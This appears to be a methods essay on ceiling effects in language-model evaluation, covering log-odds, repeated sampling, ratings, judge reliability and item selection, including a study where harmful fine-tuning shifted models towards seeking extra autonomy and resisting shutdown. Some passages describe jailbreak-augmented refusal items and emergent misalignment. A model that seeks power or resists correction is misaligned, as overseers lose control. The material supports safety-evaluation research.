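Repeated sampling runs an item m times and counts how many responses fall in each category. It needs only the model's text output, so it works with closed models and with models that reason before answering. It also captures refusals and other replies that a comparison of two labels would miss.

The standard error of estimated log-odds grows towards both ends of the scale, so the method is practical in the middle but needs very many runs near 0% or 100%. Estimating the log-odds to within half a unit either way at 95% confidence takes about 62 runs if the rate is 50%, 170 if it is 90%, 1,550 if it is 99%, and 15,400 if it is 99.9%. Testing eight items near 99% under two conditions would take nearly 25,000 runs.

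A technical fault can also create a false ceiling. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, a study of benchmarks that language models score, found that the service relaying the requests had stored its first responses. At first, 99.8% of repeated requests returned an exact copy. An experimenter who missed this would conclude that the model's answers never vary. The response identifiers exposed the problem, so they are worth saving.

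When the budget allows only a few runs per item, changing the order of the options is often more useful than repeating the same prompt. *GYROval* cites a comparison on the same budget in which GPT-4's agreement score was 62.5% with varied orders and 60.9% with plain repeats, while ChatGPT's scores were 58.7% and 55.6%. These gains are small, but varying the order also reveals position lock, which repeating a single order can't do.

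### Graded ratings

A rating from 1 to 5 requires no special access either, and it can show a change from 5 to 4 that a yes/no question would miss. But the model has to use the part of the scale that the effect would push its answers towards. Song and Hong showed in *Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (September 2026) that this can fail badly.

They took 14 items from a Korean survey on digital skills, seven about computers and seven about mobile devices. Each item asked whether the respondent could do something without help and offered four answer categories, from "not at all" to "very much". They compared the answers of 6,245 adults with those gpt-oss-120B gave in the role of 1,300 personas chosen to match the population in age, education, region and sex.

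| | People, computer | Model, computer | People, mobile | Model, mobile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in the lowest category | 21.5% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 0.3% |
| Lowest category on all seven items | 14.2% | 0% | 6.5% | 0% |
| Highest category on all seven items | 10.7% | 11.2% | 10.8% | 4.4% |

The model avoided the bottom category and used the four-point scale almost as a three-point one, rather than simply favoring the top category. A condition that made the personas less skilled would therefore have had less room to change the answers than the printed scale suggests.

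Song and Hong analysed the answers with a Rasch model, which places respondents and items on one log-odds scale. In the version they used, the log-odds of choosing category s + 1 rather than category s are

ln( P(s + 1) / P(s) ) = θ − δ − τ_s

where θ is the respondent's skill, δ is the difficulty of the item, and τ_s is a threshold shared by all items. When almost nobody uses the lowest category, the data hardly determine the first threshold. For the mobile items, the estimate was −14.7 from the model's answers and −2.25 from people's. For the computer items, the calculation on the model's answers did not converge at all.

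The usual remedy is to merge a rarely used category with its neighbour. Merging made the calculation work on the model's answers. But when Song and Hong merged the same two categories in the human data, 25.8% of people had the lowest possible score on the computer items and 8.6% on the mobile ones. Person separation, the spread of the skill estimates relative to their error, fell from 3.31 to 2.26 on the computer items and from 2.59 to 2.22 on the mobile ones. The merge would have solved a problem found only in the model's answers and worsened the floor effect in the human data. An experimenter who merges categories because one model leaves them empty could remove the headroom needed to measure another model or condition.

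Changing the prompt helped little. Removing an instruction to avoid stereotypes left use of the lowest category at 0.2 to 0.3%, and reversing the order of the categories raised it to at most 0.4%. Adding details of how a matched person used digital devices raised it to about 1.3%. Even when the persona had not used the internet in the past month, the model chose the lowest category for only 17% of the computer items, compared with 78% for people in the same position. Internal consistency, a common check on questionnaires, did not reveal the problem, since it was about 0.94 for the model on both sets of items, compared with 0.965 (computer) and 0.938 (mobile) for people. The study covers one model and one questionnaire, but a pilot that counts how often the model uses each category would expose the same problem elsewhere.

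A Tobit model is one way to analyse ratings that do bunch at an end. It assumes an unobserved score y* that continues beyond the scale, so that a 5 on a five-point scale means "5 or more":

y* = β₀ + β₁ · condition + ε,  y = min( max(y*, 1), 5 )

where ε is normally distributed. *The As-If Machine* (2026) used this model to check whether a ceiling had hidden an effect on people's attitudes. On the question with the most answers at the top, about 27% of participants in each condition chose the maximum. The estimated effect was 0.02 standard deviations with or without the correction, so the ceiling was probably not to blame. The method learns about the unobserved scores from the other 73% of answers. If 99% of a model's ratings were at the maximum, the estimate would depend almost entirely on the assumption of a normal distribution.

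Switching from categories to ratings does not always change a study's conclusion. *Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas* (2026) first had GPT-5.4 choose one of three ways of handling emotions at work, then had it rate each from 1 to 5. The links between personality and strategy were largely the same, and every significant correlation kept its direction. This suggests that the forced choice did not create the pattern, but it is not evidence that ratings are more sensitive to small changes.

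Two other formats get more detail from a scale. If token probabilities are available, the experimenter can weight each rating by its probability and record the average, which can change even when the most probable rating stays the same. Tsvilodub and colleagues advise against this method because it cost more and brought no clear gain in accuracy, but they didn't test its sensitivity to a change in condition. Without token probabilities, the experimenter can ask the model to write a probability for every option, a format supported by *QSTN* (2025), a software tool for giving questionnaires to language models. The written numbers may still cluster at round values such as 95%, and the experimenter can check whether they match how often the model picks each option only by running the question repeatedly.

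### Ranking and pairwise choice

Two replies can fall in the same category and still differ. A flat refusal and a refusal that offers some safe advice both count as "refused", but a judge who sees them side by side can say which is more helpful. Ranking extends this comparison to more than two replies. Pairwise comparison and ranking both need a human or model judge, but neither needs access to probabilities.

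Steigerwald and Albrecht (2026), in *From "Help" to Helpful*, combined categories with ranking. Eleven language models wrote subject lines for 23 German emails of the kind people send to counselling services. Five counsellors and four AI systems sorted the lines into "Good", "Fair" and "Poor" and ranked them within each group. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o tied at 73% "Good". Ranking separated them on average, at 3.21 for GPT-4o and 3.46 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, where 1 is best, although both had a median rank of 3.

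Steigerwald and Albrecht describe the gain from ranking as incremental and think the categories are enough for most practical decisions. Even "incremental" may overstate the gain. They kept only subject lines on which enough assessors agreed, which left 15 from GPT-4o and 11 from GPT-3.5 Turbo. If the average rank of a subject line varied with a standard deviation of only 1, the difference between the two models would have a standard error of 0.4, more than the gap of 0.25. The tied score of 73% also isn't close to the maximum, so the tie doesn't show a ceiling effect in the categories.

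A forced ranking produces an order even where no difference matters. If a judge compares two equally good models on 23 emails and can't declare a tie, one of them must win at least 12. Significance at the 5% level in a sign test would take 17 wins, and even that would only show that the judge consistently preferred one model's replies, not that the difference was large. It helps to allow ties and to ask how much better the preferred reply is.

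Rankings also lose any change that affects all options equally. If a model ranks three strategies under two conditions, and the second condition makes it equally more willing to use all three, the ranking stays the same. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar point about counting how often a respondent chooses each option within a set. The counts always add up to the same total, so they don't support comparisons between respondents and can create false correlations between traits. The paper instead uses graded preferences between two statements and estimates the underlying traits with a statistical model. In an experiment on one model, it is simpler to have the judge compare replies from the two conditions directly.

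### What more items can't fix when a model is the judge

Anand measured how precisely language-model judges can separate systems. In the main study, 42 systems (14 models with three prompts each) answered items from three public benchmarks, and nine judges scored each answer three times from 0 to 5. A fourth set consisted of items chosen because systems differed on them. The measurement model splits a score into parts for the system s, the item i, the judge j, their combinations, and the variation between repeats r:

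X = μ + ν_s + ν_i + ν_j + ν_si + ν_sj + ν_ij + ν_sij + ν_r

When all systems face the same items and judges, only the parts that involve the system affect the comparison between them. The error variance of a system's average score is then

σ_δ² = σ_si²/n_i + σ_sj²/n_j + σ_sij²/(n_i n_j) + σ_e²/(n_i n_j n_r)

where n_i, n_j and n_r are the numbers of items, judges and repeats. The second term, σ_sj²/n_j, doesn't contain the number of items. It reflects each judge's particular taste for some systems over others. With a single judge and an unlimited number of items, the other terms vanish and this one remains. Reliability, the share of the variance in average scores that comes from real differences between systems, can therefore never exceed

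σ_s² / (σ_s² + σ_sj²)

The limit that Anand calls a ceiling restricts the reliability of the comparison, not the scores themselves. For the benchmark MT-Bench, the limit was 0.60 with all nine judges and 0.80 with only the six current ones. For the other sets of items, it was between 0.83 and 0.93 with current judges, so a single good judge can be enough.

With one judge and 30 items, a difference on MT-Bench had to be at least 0.63 points to reach significance. The variance components imply that unlimited items would lower this threshold only to about 0.47, and that adding a second judge while keeping the same 30 items would lower it to about 0.48. These thresholds give 50% power, and the 80% usually used in planning an experiment would require differences 43% larger. The 17 published MT-Bench improvements that Anand could convert to this scale had a median of 0.17 points, and all were too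 small to detect by this standard.

The same reasoning applies if the systems are two conditions of one model. A judge might prefer the replies from one condition because they are longer, and adding items would measure this preference more precisely without removing it. Length accounted for 13 to 17% of the variance between systems on the public benchmarks. Several judges from different companies are a better safeguard than several from one company, because open-weight judges in the study disagreed about twice as much across model families as within them.

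The share of variance due to the systems also rose, from 4.8% to 8.4%, when the judge used MT-Bench's own template, a scale from 1 to 10 and some reference answers. All three changed together, so the contribution of the longer scale is unknown.

Pairwise choice nearly removed the limit on reliability. When four judges compared each system's reply with one from GPT-4o mini, the maximum reliability with a single judge was 0.986 (interval 0.934 to 1). The estimate comes from only 11 systems, but even the lower end of the interval is above every limit Anand measured for ratings. Win rates ranged from 10% to 87%, so they weren't saturated, though they could be if one reply in each pair were clearly better.

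The disadvantage of comparing replies in pairs is position bias. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its reply came first, which is more than the median improvement of 7 points in 53 published comparisons. Showing each pair in both orders balances this out on average, but small differences are still hard to detect. With one judge and 500 items, a system needed a lead of about 10 points to reach statistical significance.

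### Choosing among the formats

The table gives the conditions under which each format is most useful.

| Format | Most useful when | Access needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds between labels | Answers are near the ceiling and the model replies with a label at once | Token probabilities | May not match the written answers |
| Repeated answers | Rates are between about 10% and 90% | Text | Very expensive near 0% or 100% |
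| Graded ratings | A pilot shows that the model uses the relevant part of the scale | Text | Ratings can bunch, and some categories may stay empty |
| Pairwise choice between conditions | Replies in the same category differ in degree | Text and a judge | Position bias, and a winner even when the difference is trivial |
| Ranking of several options | The order matters more than the size of the differences | Text and a judge | Misses changes that affect all options equally |

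## Choosing items that leave room for change

Log-odds and ratings extract more information from items that are already saturated. The experimenter can also replace those items with ones on which the model's answers are more divided. This works without access to probabilities and with only two answer categories.

### How much a single item can reveal

Song and Hong analysed their questionnaire with a Rasch model for rating scales. With only two response categories, the model is simpler:

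p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β)))

Here θ is the language model's position and β is the item's, both on the log-odds scale. In a maths test, θ is ability and β is difficulty. How often the model gives the answer depends only on the gap between them, and when the gap is zero, the model gives the answer half of the time.

An answer is most informative about θ when it is hardest to predict. Its information is p(1 − p), which also determines how far a small shift moves a rate. As *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) explains, the standard error of θ is 1 divided by the square root of the summed information. The table applies this to items that all have the same rate.

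| Rate | Information per item | Items equal to one at 50% | Items for a standard error of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 1 | 45 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 1.6 | 70 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 2.8 | 124 |
| 95% | 0.0475 | 5.3 | 234 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 25 | 1,123 |

Some versions of the model give each item a discrimination parameter, a, which multiplies the gap θ − β and makes the information a²p(1 − p). A higher a increases the information when θ is near β but can reduce it when θ is far from β. If the gap is 3, an item with a = 1 has a rate of 95% and information of 0.045. With a = 2, the rate is 99.8% and the information is only 0.010.

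Informative items can be rare in existing safety benchmarks. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that the vast majority of items in AIR-Bench 2024, SafetyBench and WMDP-Bio revealed little about a model of median safety. In Anthropic Red Team and SimpleSafety, nearly all models answered most items safely. An experimenter who draws items at random from such a benchmark will mostly get saturated ones.

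Estimates of an item's information are uncertain because the experimenter doesn't know β exactly. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) calculated each item's information with and without allowing for this uncertainty. The rank correlation between the two results was +0.28 for a fairly weak reference model and −0.40 for a fairly strong one, so the two methods would have picked quite different items. Keeping a broad band of items is safer than picking the few that look best.

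### A pilot to select the items

With one model and one baseline, the experimenter doesn't need to fit a Rasch model. A pilot is enough:

1. Run the baseline condition, with exactly the prompt planned for the main comparison, on a large pool of candidate items, several times each.
2. Estimate each item's rate separately for each order of the options, so that position lock doesn't pass for a divided answer.
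3. Keep the items in a middle band, such as 20% to 80%.
4. Run these items again and drop those that leave the band.
5. Run both conditions afresh for the main comparison.

The last two steps are necessary because some items get into the band by luck. Suppose 900 of 1,000 candidates have a true rate of 95% and the other 100 have a true rate of 50%. The experimenter runs each item ten times and keeps it if the answer of interest appears two to eight times. Items at 95% have only an 8.6% chance of being kept, but there are so many of them that they make up 44% of the items kept.

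| Stage | Items at 95% | Items at 50% | Average rate in the answers used to select | Average rate in fresh answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 900 | 100 | – | 90.5% |
| After the first round | 78 | 98 | 63% | 70% |
| After the second round | 7 | 96 | 52% | 53% |

The lucky items return to 95% when the experimenter runs them again. This regression to the mean can create a false effect. If the experimenter used the first-round answers as the baseline and collected new answers only for the second condition, the rate would seem to rise from 63% to 70% even if the conditions were identical. With ten runs per item, that rise is more than five standard errors.

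A related bias remains even with fresh answers. A condition may change which items the model gives split answers to without changing its average over the whole pool. Items at 50% under the baseline would then tend to move towards the pool's average of 90.5% under the other condition, which would look like an increase. The experimenter can measure this shift by rewording the baseline in an irrelevant way and running it on the same items.

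The selected items also don't represent ordinary use. In the invented pool, a drop of one log-odds unit lowers the rate by 23 points on items at 50%, but by 9 points on average over all 1,000 candidates. The 23-point drop is good evidence that the condition affects the model, but it overstates how often users would notice the effect. Estimating that frequency requires a random sample of ordinary requests, which the experimenter can run alongside the selected items.

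Reading some of the replies also helps. An item can be at 50% because its wording is ambiguous or the scorer is inconsistent, and a condition might then change how the model interprets the question rather than the tendency under study.

### Searching for items near the boundary

Sometimes the pool contains hardly any divided items, as in Kang's study. The experimenter then has to write new ones. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, automated this with a method called Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, which searches for items that a given model passes about half of the time. They applied it to four tasks:

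- refusing harmful requests
- helping with harmless requests that look harmful
- following formatting constraints
- keeping to a correct answer when the user disputes it

Wang and colleagues first built a difficulty scale. For each task, they generated 500 items by combining a plain request with up to three additions that make it harder, such as a role-play frame, a length limit or a persuasive argument. Nine open-weight models with 4 to 72 billion parameters answered each item up to 40 times. If every model gave the same result in all of its first 14 answers to an item, they dropped the item, and otherwise they collected the other 26 answers. (A model with a true pass rate of 20% would fail all 14 times only 4.4% of the time.) They then kept an item if at least one model passed it between 20% and 80% of the time, which left 183 to 416 items per task, and fitted a Rasch model.

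The search itself works on one target model. It picks a request and some additions, measures the pass rate p̂, and gives the combination a reward of

1 − 2 · |p̂ − 0.5|

which is highest at 50%. Later rounds favour requests and additions that have earned high rewards. If an item is too easy, the search shifts towards more additions, and if it is too hard, towards fewer. It accepts an item if the pass rate is between 40% and 60% (45% and 55% for formatting constraints), and stops at 50 items, after 1,000 rounds, or after 200 rounds without a new one.

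To test the search, Wang and colleagues ran it on each of the nine models and estimated the difficulty of the resulting items from all nine models' answers. They then used the Rasch model to predict how often each model would pass the items chosen for it. The predicted rate was between 40% and 60% in 29 of the 36 combinations of model and task. The worst result was 83%, for a small DeepSeek model on harmful requests. Stronger models received harder items, with rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.97. The correlations were still 0.82 to 0.97 when Wang and colleagues left out each model's answers to its own items, so the result doesn't depend on those answers.

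Placing new models on the scale was less reliable. When five models from other families were tested, they fell outside the range of the original nine in seven of 20 combinations of model and task. The search produced about 50 new items for six of these seven combinations. For phi-4 on harmful requests, the estimate was 2.26 from all the original items and 2.80 from only those picked by an adaptive procedure. The reported standard errors, 0.03 and 0.05, are far too small to explain the gap. They are calculated as if the item difficulties were known, but the difficulties were not very stable. Leaving out one of the nine models typically moved an item's difficulty by about 0.1 units, around three times the shift expected by chance under the Rasch model, and a few items moved by more than 10 units.

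It is debatable whether the harder items still measure refusal. The additions for harmful requests came from a list of 397 jailbreak techniques, so an item at 50% also measures how well the model resists a particular trick. Two models could be at 50% on the same item for different reasons. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a language model wrote and judged most of the items, and that the search can only use additions from its list.

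The method was designed to compare models, but an experimenter comparing two conditions of one model can use the search without the shared scale, which avoids 18,000 runs on the reference models for every 50 new items. Fresh answers are still necessary because an item with a true rate of 70% has a measured rate between 40% and 60% in about 12% of samples of 40 answers. A search that tries hundreds of items will accept some items like this.

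### Corrupting the context

Making existing items harder takes less work. Bradley (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Evaluations*, did this by garbling the passage that accompanies a question. Each character of the passage is replaced with probability g by a random one, while the question and answer options stay intact. The test produces a curve of scores as g increases, rather than a single score.

Bradley took 10,000 questions about short passages and had GPT-4o write two wrong answers for each. Many of these questions can be answered without the passage. In early experiments, the best model still answered about 65% correctly when the passage was completely garbled, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. Bradley therefore kept only the 1,027 questions that both GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro got wrong without the passage.

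The 12 models' scores on intact passages were close to saturation and hard to tell apart. At g = 0.3 the scores had largely separated, and Bradley considers 0.2 to 0.5 the most informative range. Comparing whole curves is better than choosing one level of g afterwards, because the experimenter could then pick the level with the most favorable difference.

The selection of questions clearly affected the results. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro were ahead of most other models up to g = 0.5 but fell behind them from 0.6, where little of the passage was legible. These two models had got the selected questions wrong without the passage, and they tended to get them wrong again. Collecting fresh answers doesn't remove this effect, because the errors are stable. Similarly, if an experiment kept only items the model fails under the baseline, any condition that made it fail on different items would appear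 to be an improvement. Bradley suggests selecting items with an independent model where possible, though even a later version of Gemini 1.5 Pro showed the same dip.

Garbling also changes the task because, as Bradley points out, the model now has to reconstruct the passage and then answer from incomplete information. Two models that understand clean text equally well could differ in how well they read damaged text. A difference that appears only at higher g may therefore have been hidden by the ceiling, or it may reflect a skill that the original test didn't require. Garbling seems a poor choice for testing refusal, since a model may comply with a harmful request only because it can't tell what the request is.

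### Spacing out the letters

*Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* (Shaki, Kraus and Wooldridge, 2023) tested GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) for effects known from human psychology. These effects usually appear in people as slower responses, but Shaki and colleagues instead measured the probability of the correct answer divided by the total probability of all relevant answers. This value was often so close to 1 that no difference between conditions could appear. They cite the "correct answer" effect in the study by Park and colleagues as the same ceiling problem.

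Their solution was to put spaces between the letters of a word, roughly as a psychologist might blur a printed one. One experiment tested whether GPT-3 recognises a word more easily after a related word. The first prompt introduced the related or unrelated word as a word. With that prompt, and 5, 10 or 15 spaces between the letters, the average probability of recognising a four-letter target rose from 56% after an unrelated word to 76% after a related one. A second prompt gave a smaller rise, from 78% to 85%. A third, which gave the first word without explanation, showed no such benefit. For numbers, they used 2 to 20 spaces.

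Shaki and colleagues checked that GPT-3 still understood the question by including 100 non-words with 15 spaces between the letters. GPT-3 rejected them with an average probability above 99%. This check is useful but not conclusive, because the strings had no vowels and were easy to reject. A model that leans towards "no" whenever letters are far apart would also have passed.

Another of their experiments is better evidence that spacing preserves the effect. They asked GPT-3 which of two animals is bigger and wrote one name in capitals. It was more accurate when the bigger animal's name was in capitals. They ran this with and without spaces for three sets of animals. The effect was in the same direction each time, but its size changed from 7 points to 4 in one set, from 4 to 6 in another and from 6 to 2 in the third. The spaced items seem to measure something similar, though not quite on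 the same scale. Experimenters can run the same check whenever some of their original items leave room for change.

Shaki and colleagues also used the answers they analysed to choose which words to keep. They dropped a word if its probability was above 99% after both related and unrelated words, or below 60% after both. For example, they dropped a word at 55% and 58% but kept one at 55% and 70%. This rule tends to exaggerate the size of a difference, but it treats both directions alike, so it can't easily explain why most results pointed the same way. They had six versions of each prompt, and could have selected words with three of them and tested the effect with the other three. Repeating the queries would not have provided fresh data, because the probabilities were the same every time.

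### What difficulty means for refusal

For refusals, the counterpart of a maths problem's difficulty is how strongly the scenario pulls the model towards helping. In the Rasch formula, p becomes the probability of refusing, θ the model's tendency to refuse and β the pull towards helping. A model may refuse every request for help with breaking into a house. If the person asking says they have lost the key to their own shed, the pull is much stronger and the model may refuse only some of the time. Milder harm, a plausible reason or indirect wording can each increase the pull. Several versions of one scenario with increasing pull form a dose series.

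However, each kind of pull toward helping also introduces another factor. When the user gives a plausible reason, the model's response depends partly on whether it believes the user, and helping may even be the right response. It is therefore reasonable to use several kinds. If a condition lowers the log-odds of refusal by a similar amount on all of them, it probably affects refusal in general. If it lowers them only where the user gives a reason, it may have made the model more trusting.

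Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones show whether a model simply declines more often. Of the nine models that Wang and colleagues used for their scale, Qwen3-30B-A3B was the best at refusing harmful requests and the worst at helping with harmless ones. This isn't a general rule, since Mistral Nemo was the worst at refusing harmful requests and the second worst at helping with harmless ones. But Qwen's result means that a higher refusal rate on borderline items alone can't show that a condition made the model better at recognising harm.

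### The direction of the effect and a positive control

The best items start somewhat below 50% if the experimenter expects the rate to rise, and somewhat above if they expect it to fall. For a rise of one log-odds unit, the sample-size formula gives 76 items per condition at a baseline of 20%, but 140 at 80%. Ideally, the rate crosses 50% halfway through the change, so a rise of one unit would start at 38% and end at 62%. This takes 62 items per condition, but starting at 50% takes only 66, so there is little reason to aim for 38% precisely. When the direction is unknown, items around 50% are the natural choice.

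A positive control, a condition known to change the behaviour, tests whether the selected items can detect a change. For refusal, this could be a system message that tells the model to be more cautious. The control should change the behaviour in the same direction as the expected effect. A message that makes the model less cautious could lower refusals from 97% to 20%, but this would not show that the items can detect an increase.

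A very strong control can also be misleading. If a control lowers the log-odds by five units, the rate on items at 97% falls to 18%, and a handful of items would be enough to detect the drop. An effect of one unit lowers the rate only to 92%, and detecting it takes about 350 items per condition. A control about as strong as the smallest effect that matters is a much better test, although the experimenter may need a separate pilot to find one.

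### How long items stay useful

Items that are well matched to one model may be saturated for the next. The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level maths problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, was about 5% in July 2025. GPT-5.4 Pro later scored 38% on the original version, as Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports. By June 2026, GPT-5.5 was at about 75% and Claude Fable 5 at 88% on a corrected version, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% on the corrected version in September 2026. It then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

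Part of this rise may come from the correction. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 12 corrected and 7 removed problems of the original 48. If a right answer could not have earned credit on any of these 19, the highest possible score on the original version was about 60%, and a model at 38% had much less headroom than it seemed. Such an item looks the same as a very hard one in a pilot, because the model fails both every time, so someone has to check the answer key to tell them apart.

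The average score also doesn't show how results vary on individual problems. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, two runs of GPT-5 Pro each solved 6 of 48 problems. Together they solved 8 different problems, so four were solved in both runs, four in only one, and 40 in neither. The two runs used different software, which may explain some of the variation.

Replacing a saturated set with a much harder one can create a floor effect instead. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, collects 68 maths problems that were still open in August 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, so a condition that makes the model worse at maths could hardly lower the score.

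Repeating the pilot is therefore worthwhile for every new model and whenever a provider updates a model under the same name. In a series of experiments, a set of items with varied difficulty stays useful for longer than one concentrated at 50%, but it is less sensitive at first. If the items' log-odds are spread evenly from −3 to 3, the average information per item is 0.15, compared with 0.25 when all are at 50%. If a later model's log-odds are three units higher, the average falls to 0.083 for the spread set and 0.045 for the concentrated set.

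## Interpreting a finding of no difference near the ceiling

Experimenters often notice a ceiling only after the main comparison has shown no difference. By then it is too late to choose better items, and they have to work out whether the ceiling hid an effect or the effect was small to begin with. One recent study allows an unusually direct check because it tested the same fine-tuned models both close to the ceiling and further from it.

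### A model that seemed unaffected by harmful training

Earlier studies had found that training a model on harmful answers in one narrow area can make it behave worse on unrelated questions. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) wanted to know how much harmful data this takes. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model that can reason before it answers, on answers to 6,000 medical questions. The baseline version was trained only on correct answers. In the other versions, subtly harmful answers replaced between 1% and 100% of the correct ones.

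The main test has 30 questions about self-interest, such as whether the model would take more access or autonomy than its task needs. Each question comes in six paraphrases, and every model answered all 180 prompts twice. Another language model sorted the replies, and only those that declined the extra resource counted as aligned. A second test with the same structure measures whether the model accepts being stopped or modified. A third has 35 harmful requests, without paraphrases. Kaplan treated the questions, not the paraphrases, as the independent units.

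Kaplan checked the error bars by comparing the two sets of answers from each model, where the true difference is zero. Across 40 set-ups, the self-interest scores typically differed by about 3 points, and the 95% interval excluded zero in two cases, which is what chance would produce. This shows that the intervals are about the right width, but not that the test can detect a real change. The evidence for that is the fully harmful version's aligned rate with reasoning on, which was 84.5%, compared with 96.6% for the baseline version.

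When 75% of the training answers were harmful, the rate with reasoning on changed by only −1.2 points (95% interval −3.2 to +1.4). A second training run with a different random seed gave a change of −2.3 points (−4.7 to +0.3). With reasoning off, the same model scored 30.4 points below its baseline of 87.8%.

The minimum detectable difference was 3.2 percentage points for the self-interest comparison with reasoning on, 6.5 to 8 points with reasoning off, and 11 to 23 points on the 35 harmful requests. On the log-odds scale, however, the test is no more sensitive near the ceiling, because a fall of 3.2 points from 96.6% is 0.70 units and a fall of 8 points from 87.8% is 0.60.

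### Whether the ceiling explains the null

Kaplan offers three explanations for the small change with reasoning on, which may all be partly right:

- The training examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed how the model answers directly.
- Reasoning gives the model's original safety training a chance to reassert itself.
- Reasoning moves every version of the model towards the ceiling, where differences shrink.

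Kaplan argues that the ceiling can't be the whole explanation, because a change of 30 points is far more than it could absorb. But percentage points are the wrong scale for this argument, since the same change in the model produces a smaller fall near the ceiling. It is better to convert the fall without reasoning to log-odds:

logit(0.878) − logit(0.574) = 1.974 − 0.298 = 1.676

and then apply this shift to the baseline with reasoning:

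logit(0.966) − 1.676 = 3.347 − 1.676 = 1.671

This corresponds to an aligned rate of 84.2%. If the ceiling were the only difference between the two settings, the rate with reasoning should have fallen by 12.4 points, almost four times the minimum detectable difference. The table shows the same calculation for other shares of harmful data.

| Harmful share | Change without reasoning (points) | Shift in log-odds | Expected change with reasoning | Observed change with reasoning (95% interval) |
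|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | −4.7 | −0.38 | −1.5 | 0.0 (−2.3 to +2.6) |
| 50% | −15.0 | −0.99 | −5.2 | −0.9 (−3.3 to +1.5) |
| 75% | −30.4 | −1.68 | −12.4 | −1.2 (−3.2 to +1.4) |
| 90% | −36.1 | −1.91 | −15.7 | −8.7 (−13.6 to −4.2) |
| 100% | −42.9 | −2.18 | −20.3 | −12.1 (−16.5 to −7.9) |

At 25%, the expected fall with reasoning is too small to detect, so the ceiling is enough to explain the lack of a difference. At 75%, the changes with and without reasoning differ by 29 points. The ceiling explains 18 of those points but not the other 11. The fall without reasoning is itself uncertain, but even if it were 21.2 points, the low end of its interval, the expected fall with reasoning would be 7.9 points.

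The case is weaker at 100%. Without reasoning, the smallest fall in the interval is 31.7 points, which would translate to 13.1 points with reasoning. The observed fall is 12.1, so the ceiling may explain nearly all of the difference. These results fit Kaplan's view that reasoning overrides some of what the model learned, but the effect is smaller than a comparison of 30 points with 1 suggests.

### What the calculation assumes

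The calculation treats all questions as equally close to the ceiling. If they differ, the same drop in log-odds can lower the average much less. Suppose that with reasoning on, 28 of the 30 questions are at 99.9% and the other two at 50%. The average is still 96.6%, but a drop of 1.68 log-odds units on every question lowers it by only 2.7 points, and the interval does not exclude a drop of that size.

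The result for fully harmful training makes this arrangement implausible, because it would have produced a fall of only 3.4 points there instead of 12.1. There is also a more general limit. If every question shifts by 1.68 units at 75% and by 2.18 at 100%, the second fall can be at most

(e^2.18 − 1) / (e^1.68 − 1) ≈ 1.8

times the first, however the questions are distributed. A fall of 12.1 points at 100% therefore implies a fall of at least 6.7 at 75%. If the questions also differ when reasoning is off, the shift on each question is larger than the average rate suggests. With a standard deviation of 2 log-odds units between questions, the ratio could reach about 2.3, which would still imply a fall of at least 5.3 points.

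Another assumption is that reasoning adds a constant to the log-odds. If reasoning multiplied the log-odds instead, as lowering the temperature does, the expected fall at 75% would be about 34 points, and the ceiling would explain even less.

Two features of the experiment could have made the observed fall smaller than the real one. Kaplan ran these models on different servers from the baseline, and the unmodified model's scores varied by up to about 3 points between servers. Adding 3 points to the observed fall gives 4.2, which is slightly below 5.3. The model also often reached its 8,000-token limit without answering. Kaplan discarded these attempts and asked again, which happened at least once on 30% of prompts even in the baseline version. If long deliberations end in misaligned answers more often than short ones, discarding them hides part of the effect.

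### Shorter reasoning and other measures

In a further experiment, Kaplan avoided discarding such replies by cutting the reasoning off after a fixed number of tokens and making the model answer. The table lists the log-odds alongside the reported changes in points.

| Reasoning tokens | Baseline aligned rate | Change at 75% harmful | In log-odds | Change at 100% harmful | In log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
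| 0 | 84.4% | −20.9 | −1.13 | −39.8 | −1.91 |
| 256 | 93.9% | −4.7 | −0.62 | −20.4 | −1.71 |
| 1,024 | 94.7% | −1.7 | −0.30 | −15.6 | −1.55 |
| 4,096 | 96.7% | −4.4 | −0.89 | −16.9 | −2.00 |

Kaplan concludes that 256 tokens of reasoning hide about four fifths of the change at 75%. Measured in log-odds, they hide a little under half. At 100%, reasoning cuts the change in percentage points by more than half but barely affects the shift in log-odds, so the ceiling explains most of its apparent protective effect.

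The result for 4,096 tokens also weakens the case that reasoning suppresses part of the change at 75%. If the fall of 4.4 points is about as uncertain as the corresponding result in the main experiment, the shift could be between 0.5 and 1.2 units, a range that includes the 1.13 measured without reasoning. The estimates also vary between runs. Without reasoning, the fall at 75% was 30.4 points in the main experiment, 20.9 in this one and 22.9 in a third. There is still reasonable evidence for suppression at 75%, but little evidence for it at 100%.

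In the third run, Kaplan replaced the reasoning with 256 tokens of dots or of one repeated sentence. The fall at 75% shrank from 22.9 points to about 15, compared with 4.7 after real reasoning. This may mean that any text before the answer helps, but if the filler raised the baseline, the fall in points would have shrunk even if the shift in log-odds stayed the same.

Kaplan also had another model rate the replies from 1 to 7. At 75%, the average rating fell by 0.02 with reasoning on, compared with 1.74 with reasoning off. This agrees with the aligned rates but adds little evidence, because 97% of the baseline replies were already rated 7.

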